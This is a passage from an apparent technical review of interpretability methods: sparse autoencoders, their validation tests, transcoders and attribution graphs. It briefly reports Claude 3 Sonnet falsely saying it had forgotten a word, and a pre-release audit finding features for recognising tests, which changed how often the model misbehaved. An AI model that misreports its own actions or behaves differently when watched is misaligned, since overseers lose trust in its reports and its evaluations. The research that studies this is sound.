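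Automated scoring can also give high marks to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, although it wrongly predicts activity on every other use of the word. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

Testing a label therefore means checking both that the concept is present when the feature is active and that the feature is active when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could check both for Arabic script, because a computer can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one feature was active, rising to 98 per cent at high activations. The feature was not active on the common prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature was. For more abstract concepts,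 Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched each label, and found that text that activated a feature strongly matched its label very well. They found it harder to measure how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present.

A feature's effect on the output gives further evidence. In a one-layer model, multiplying a feature's direction by the MLP's output weights and the unembedding shows which tokens the feature promotes. This method comes directly from the path expansion of 2021. The Arabic feature promoted Arabic characters. When Claude judged from a feature's description whether the feature would promote a given token, it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing. This check is fairly independent because the SAE's training used no information about the output.

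### Steering

Researchers can also change a feature's activation and observe what the model does. To set the activation of feature i to a value v, they add the difference to the model's own activation:

x′ = x + (v − f_i(x)) d_i

Setting v to zero ablates the feature. Taking v from a run on another prompt is activation patching along the feature's direction. Cunningham and colleagues did this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and needed to patch fewer SAE features than PCA components to bring the output equally close to its target. In steering, the researcher chooses v, often well beyond the feature's normal range.

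The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to generate text describing itself as the bridge. Fixing the feature for code errors at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. At minus five times, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Raising a feature for addition made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with an explanation that the function adds its inputs.

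These results are more convincing than a list of matching texts. The researchers chose the labels by looking at where the features were active, then tested them on prompts where the features were inactive, and the effects matched the labels. However, an activation of ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use, so steering, like patching along a direction, does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

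A label also doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will steer the model's output. An Anthropic note from May 2026 gives an example using features from cross-layer transcoders (covered in a later section), which researchers label in much the same way as SAE features. Two features responded to the word "green" and promoted tokens related to green. When the model had to name the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed its answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features about hexadecimal colour codes. Inhibiting it on the question "What is the hex value of green?" changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

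The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average position |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
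| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based on the texts that most activate a feature, which are the usual basis for its label, were hardly better than chance. Adding information about later features helped, but the ranking was still poor. The sample was only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

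### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

The main advantage of a dictionary is that researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Older methods, such as linear probes, start from a concept and a set of examples, then search for a direction that separates the examples with the concept from those without it. If the model represents different concepts, the search can miss them. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a small model trained on the board game Othello, which represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Researchers had first assumed that it would represent whether the piece was black or white.

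In their own example, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model replied that it had, although its architecture makes forgetting the word impossible. Among the features active just before its answer, they noticed one for internal conflict and dilemmas, which they had not expected to matter. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it.

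They also built directions for several concepts by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, using the same few examples they had used to find the features. None of these directions had an interpretable set of top examples, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The comparison used very few examples, and they are careful not to conclude that probes are worse in general.

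In all these cases, the dictionary supplies a hypothesis about what the model represents. Its features depend on the training data, the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, as well as on the model. The next section covers tests of whether the features are the model's own, including comparisons with random baselines and analysis of how features split or absorb one another.

### What a dictionary of one layer leaves out

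An SAE describes activations at one layer, one token position at a time. Its encoder detects a feature but is not part of the model, so it doesn't show how earlier layers computed that feature. The SAE also doesn't identify the later heads, neurons or features that use the feature, and the two features for "green" show how much this can matter. Transcoders and attribution graphs were attempts to supply these connections.

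The features also don't show how information moves between positions. Templeton and colleagues studied the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', which Claude 3 Sonnet continues with "sad". A feature for wanting to be alone was active from the word "alone" onwards, and a feature for sadness was active on "John feels". Of all the active features, these two reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" the most when ablated. Attention heads must have carried information from John's statement to the later words, but the two features don't show which heads did so or why they attended to the statement.

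## Tests of whether dictionary features are the model's own

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary for any activations it trains on, and an automatic labeller will find a description for most entries. Neither step shows that the model uses those features. Researchers have tested this by building artificial data from features they chose, comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones, training the same SAE more than once, and trying SAE features on practical tasks.

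### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 drawn at random in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time, which is a closer match than anyone could arrange for a real model.

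In one version of the test, every direction was equally likely to be active. An SAE counted as finding a direction if one of its features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a nested design described below) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations of 20 directions come close to any given activation. A TopK SAE, however, found 99.9 per cent of the directions.

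In the other version, some directions were active thousands of times more often than others, which is closer to what happens in language. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. With these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of directions account for nearly 60 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

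These artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike concepts in text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds of them form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, to reflect that a real model probably has more features than any dictionary.

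Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE feature to the true feature it most resembled and scored how well one predicted the other. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's occurrences it detects. A perfect score is 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. A common explanation for poor SAE results is that real models may not store concepts as single directions, but it doesn't apply here because every true feature in this data is a linear direction by construction.

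Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that an SAE can reconstruct activations better with worse features. They tested a matching pursuit SAE, which picks its features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before picking the next. When they made the true features overlap more, this SAE explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is best, and neither ranking looks settled. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, which did not include plain TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. The disagreement may be partly due to scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's F1 score averages over the SAE's features, so it does not fall when the SAE fails to learn a true feature, while Korznikov and colleagues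 measured how closely the dictionary matched the true features.

### Splitting and absorption

Concepts come at different levels of generality, and an SAE's loss does not specify which level to use. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for golden retrievers, terriers and other breeds. Researchers call this feature splitting. The set of features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and no size is obviously the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) makes a similar point by using a second SAE to break single features of the first into more specific ones.

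Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the token "lion". Suppose the model adds a direction g for every word that starts with L and also adds a direction s for "lion", where g and s are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation at "lion" is then g + s.

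An SAE with one feature for g and one for s reconstructs this exactly. Both features are active at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. But the SAE could instead learn a lion feature whose direction is g + s. This reconstructs the activation equally well on its own, with a penalty of

λ‖g + s‖ = √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ

Nothing changes for "lemon", which still activates the general feature. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the lion feature has absorbed the first letter and the "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion". A penalty that counts active features has the same effect, because "lion" then activates one feature instead of two.

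Inspecting the texts that activate the feature would seem to confirm the label "starts with L", because every one of them contains such a word. The exceptions show up only when someone searches for L-words that fail to activate it. Ablating the feature would also understate how much the model relies on first letters. The sparsity penalty alone causes this mismatch between the dictionary and the model.

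Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce this problem. A small first block of features has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as does a larger block that contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early features can't rely on more specific features to complete the reconstruction, so they tend to represent general concepts.

### Partly random autoencoders

Real activations come without an answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues built controls. Each control is an SAE in which training can't freely change one part:

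- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, and only its encoder learns. If it equals a normal SAE on some metric, a good score on that metric is not evidence that the learned directions are meaningful.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting each feature, and learns only the thresholds and the directions. If it equals a normal SAE, a good score is not evidence that the SAE has learned when a concept is present.
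- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If it equals a normal SAE, good scores do not require directions that have moved far from a random start.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. Probing means picking the one or five features that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, and training a classifier on them, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features:

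| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This summary somewhat favours the baselines because it takes the probing score from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure. In 30 comparisons across two models, trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at one-feature probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

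The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a real feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise the overlap with a real feature to roughly 30 times the chance level while staying within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but this doesn't exclude a partial match. They also tried stricter limits, and at 0.95 probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This strengthens their case, though even this limit allows a component of 0.31.

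The frozen encoder is the cleaner control for probing. Its features respond to random patterns, yet its best single feature scores 0.64, which is more than 60 per cent of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's 0.72. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by luck. A probing score therefore means little until researchers subtract the score of a random dictionary of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

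### Autoencoders for models that have learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained SAEs on the resulting models. They scored each feature's label by asking a language model whether the marked tokens in a text activate the feature.

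In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the randomised versions scored about as well as labels for the trained one. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

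That last result suggests that SAEs can find interpretable features in a random network because the same token normally starts from the same vector, and the layers above preserve much of this regularity. An SAE can then find a feature accurately labeled "lion", even though the feature reflects the input text and the model has learned nothing about lions. Heap and colleagues think random networks may preserve sparse structure in their input, or perhaps add some of their own, but they don't settle which.

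Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and here the trained and randomised models differed. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. A feature that responds to the same idea in many different words is better evidence.

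### Training the same autoencoder again

If a dictionary lists the model's own features, training a second SAE on the same activations should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this with SAEs trained on identical data in the same order, differing only in their random initialization. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

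Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, they shared 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, on average about 35 per cent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had good labels, so a single training run evidently misses features that people would find meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with the nearest feature in the other SAE was only 0.10.

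The overlap in features was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. The instability therefore depends partly on choices that researchers can change, although the trend towards larger dictionaries makes it worse.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that fail to recur matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of a chosen SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, though most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The average isn't comparable with the 42 per cent above, because they used a different model and a smaller dictionary,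 and looked only at decoder vectors.

The unstable features, which almost never recurred, were also less important. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their labels more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable features still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less.

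They also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same part of the activation space. Two pairs of axes can describe the same plane without sharing an axis, and an SAE may likewise divide up a region with no natural axes in different ways on different runs. If so, the region is real, but the individual features are partly a product of the SAE. The evidence is only suggestive, because the region has an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the whole space, and regions that large overlap a good deal anyway. An SAE built from features that recurred across many runs reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one.

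### Training on less data

The amount of training data affects features and benchmark scores differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Their reconstruction was already close to the reference. Scores for automated labels showed no clear trend and were sometimes higher with less data.

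The features themselves kept changing. Using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose, Ghosh and colleagues measured how many features each smaller run shared with the reference, on Gemma 2 2B:

| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

A weaker test, which checked whether a feature's encoder and decoder vectors had the same partner, gave much higher figures. For BatchTopK at 5 million activations, 66.6 per cent of features passed, but most of them were not very similar to their partners. One feature for medical words was paired with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

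Missing data explains only part of the low percentages. SAEs trained on identical data can share as few as 30 per cent of their features, so 28.9 per cent may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data makes two dictionaries converge if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The experiments with repeated training suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. They advise training on less data when the aim is a good benchmark score, and checking reproducibility when the claim is about an individual feature.

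### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many of these comparisons rely on SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025), the standard suite of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* In one check, he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any difference between the scores was noise. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level.

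For one-feature probing, the required difference was 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above is 0.029, too small to establish with one evaluation of each. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds, but a tie between a trained SAE and a baseline can still result from an imprecise metric as well as from a poor dictionary. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, requires a difference of only 0.004.

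Two of the tests failed more badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most associated with one class, such as a profession, and measures whether a classifier for that class loses more accuracy than classifiers for the others. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, and measures how much removing the relevant features reduces the bias. When these tests removed 500 features, scores fell as the SAE trained, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

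He also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting. On several tests, a different SAE scored best with each of the three training seeds. Most published improvements to SAEs are about as large as the differences among these four, so some may be due to chance. The tests do broadly agree when the SAEs are very different.

### Probing and steering as practical tests

Another way to judge a dictionary is by whether it helps with a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts with harmful intent, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Classifiers built on a few SAE features generalised worse than a linear probe on the raw activations. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues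 also found that SAE-based probes generally did no better than simple classifiers.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering Gemma 2 models towards a given concept and of detecting the concept in text. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept.

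The steering result depends partly on how the feature is chosen. AxBench picked SAE features by their labels, which are a poor guide to steering, as the two features for "green" showed. The dictionary may therefore contain a better feature than the one tested, but having to search for it removes much of the convenience that labels were supposed to provide.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) gives a more general defence of SAEs. These tasks start from a known concept, and it would be surprising if an SAE that never saw the labelled examples did better than a method trained on them. The paper argues that the results above are compatible with the successes of SAEs, which come mostly from finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, such as the feature for internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet.

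This is a good reply to the probing results and to the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 on SynthSAEBench, where the classifiers were given the correct labels, but it is a weaker reply to the other tests. An incomplete dictionary is still useful for exploration, since one useful discovery is worth having even if the SAE missed ten others. But failing to find a concept in an incomplete dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for signs of deception. Researchers also need to check discoveries by another method, because random networks yield well-labelled features too.

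### What developers have done since

Google DeepMind continued to develop SAEs, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection covers every layer, so outside researchers can study these models without paying to train their own dictionaries.

Anthropic has used SAE features to audit models before release. In its September 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for features related to the model recognizing that it was being tested. Suppressing some of these features made the model misbehave somewhat more often in certain tests. This example fits the argument for discovery fairly well, since the researchers used the features to decide what to examine and then intervened to check whether it mattered.

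Two methods from 2026 read activations without a sparse dictionary. In one, the natural language autoencoder, a language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description replaces the list of active features, so nobody has to label features afterwards. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true, just as it doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features are the model's own.

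The Jacobian lens uses derivatives to estimate how an activation in the middle of the model affects later states, and translates the activation into the tokens it makes more likely. Its readings therefore describe what the model is disposed to output. Like attribution patching, it relies on a linear approximation and can fail for the same reasons.

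## Attribution graphs: how they are built and what they have found

An attribution graph shows what activated a model's features on a single prompt and which later features they affected. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows only which features are active at one layer. The attribution graph method combines two ideas from 2024: building circuits out of SAE features, and training sparse networks called transcoders to replace a model's MLPs.

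### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. An SAE never reconstructs an activation x perfectly, so they kept the remainder, ε:

x = x̂ + ε

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. This sum is exact, so they could treat every feature and every error ε as a node in the model and ask how much the output would change if that node were patched. Each SAE had about 33,000 features, too many to patch one by one, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients and kept the nodes whose estimates exceeded a threshold.

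One task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", not "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because some of those nodes are errors, and a single error vector contains everything the SAE missed at that point. Performance dropped severely when the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream.

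Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. To correct it, they took these steps:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers, which had 67 features.
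2. Inspect the texts and tokens associated with each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession. They rejected 55 features.
3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

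| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Without them, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The corrected classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no male nurses or female professors. Removing neurons worked much less well. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5 per cent. Finding a cue that nobody suspects would be a harder test, because they had planted this one themselves and gender is easy to recognise in the texts that activate a feature.

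### Transcoders

The gradients used to find a sparse feature circuit pass through MLPs, and an MLP's gradient changes with the prompt. A result from one prompt may therefore not hold for other inputs, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. We still don't know whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames activate the later feature in other texts.

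Their solution was the transcoder, a sparse network that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

An SAE has nearly the same equations but tries to reproduce its own input. A transcoder feature instead spans the MLP, reading from the residual stream before it and writing to the stream after it. Let d_s be the vector that feature s writes (a column of W_dec), and e_t the vector with which a later feature t reads (a row of W_enc). At the same token position, the direct contribution of s to t is

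z_s (d_s · e_t)

Only z_s depends on the prompt, since the dot product comes from the weights alone, like the virtual weights of the 2021 framework. The remaining nonlinearity is the ReLU, which acts on each feature separately after its inputs are summed.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn about a feature without reading any text that activates it. They picked a random feature in GPT-2 small and, keeping the words of the prompts hidden, looked only at which earlier features contributed to it. To interpret the earliest features, they multiplied each one's reading vector by the embedding matrix, which shows the tokens that would activate it directly. These were features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that the chosen feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Smith 2017; Jones 2021)", and confirmed this by checking the texts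 that activate it most strongly.

Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

### The cross-layer transcoder

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach into a method for large models. Graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer tend to contain long chains of near-identical features. The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so earlier information becomes a smaller share of it unless later layers amplify that information, and each amplification appears as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path consisted of seven steps between features for Copenhagen.

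The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges such chains. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the output of the MLP there, the feature activations and the reconstructed output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

The matrix W_dec^{k→ℓ} determines what the features of layer k write to the MLP output at layer ℓ. Training minimises

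loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

The first term is the reconstruction error summed over layers. In the second, ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants the researcher chooses. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the loss than a moderately active one.

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the whole chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model does amplify the concept layer by layer, the graph doesn't show this.

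Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The largest CLT for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token, and the largest for Haiku had 235.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the CLT for the MLPs gives a replacement model. It is a fairly rough copy, since even the largest one for the research model chose the same next token only about half the time, on prompts selected to be non-trivial. Small errors in early layers also grow in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

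1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, the factors by which it normalises the residual stream, and its MLP outputs.
2. Run the replacement model with the stored patterns and factors held fixed.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

All activations and logits then match the original model's exactly. The construction guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

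The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error nodes for the differences added in step 3, and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of a source node s on a target node t. For two features, it is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Here d_s^ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and the sum runs from the layer where s reads to the layer just before t. The matrix J^ℓ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position reaches the target's position. It is computed with the attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs held fixed, so the edge excludes any effect that passes through another feature.

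Because everything between two features is now linear, the input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a target has three sources. The first is a feature active at 2 with a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A token embedding contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes −0.4. The input is

1.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.1

If the target's JumpReLU threshold is 0.5, its input of 1.1 is above the threshold, so its activation is also 1.1. Without the source feature's contribution of 1.2, the input would be −0.1 and the target would be inactive. The error node's contribution of −0.4 is added to the input like any other, but nobody can trace it further because error nodes have no inputs.

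### The 2021 method with MLPs included

The path expansion that Elhage and colleagues applied to attention-only models, with attention patterns held fixed, also works for J^ℓ. At each layer, information either stays at its position or moves through the OV circuit of an attention head, scaled by the attention weight. Suppose feature s at position j and feature t at position i have one attention layer between them. Leaving out normalisation, the weight is

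w(s→t) = e_t · d_s + Σ_h A^h_ij e_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h d_s

The first term applies only if both features are at the same position. Replacing d_s with a token embedding and e_t with a row of the unembedding gives the formula for the one-layer model in the first section. A path that an MLP would have blocked now ends at a feature, and a new path starts there. Like the original expansion, the method takes the attention patterns as given.

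The first term is the same on every prompt, so researchers can also read it from the CLT's weights for all pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues found this difficult because millions of features share one residual stream, so even two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to unrelated concepts. The results improved when the researchers also took into account how often and how strongly each pair was active together. But this method handles inhibition poorly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active when the other is.

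### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the worked example, the three inputs of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.63, 0.16 and 0.21. Let N be the matrix of these shares. The entries of N² measure influence along paths of two edges, those of N³ along paths of three edges, and so on, so the total influence of each node on each other is

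B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They rank nodes by their total influence on the output logits and keep those that together account for about 80 per cent of it, then remove most of the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The cutoff is arbitrary and makes a big difference. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while two other settings left 27 and 236.

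Next, researchers read the graph and label its features. Many features have nearly the same function on a given prompt, so researchers combine them into groups called supernodes. In one prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked in every case, so the simple diagrams in their papers depend a good deal on human judgement.

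A finished graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in the original model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The later layers then run normally, except that the attention patterns stay fixed. To inhibit a feature, the researchers often set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, because setting it to zero can have too little effect.

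If the graph has an edge from A to B, changing A in the original model is almost guaranteed to change B, because these tests use the same fixed weights as the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the path, and Lindsey and colleagues place most weight on changes in the model's output.

### An invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised its acronym. In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote their first letter in the right place. These lead to features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, then to features for "DAG", and finally to the output. Other features activate when the text is partway through an acronym that starts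 with N.

To test the three paths, the researchers reversed the sign of each word's features. This suppressed the features for that word's letter, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened those for "DA". Reversing the feature for A in second place had only a minor effect on the output. A clear effect required five times that strength, partly because this group contained one feature, compared with six in the group for D.

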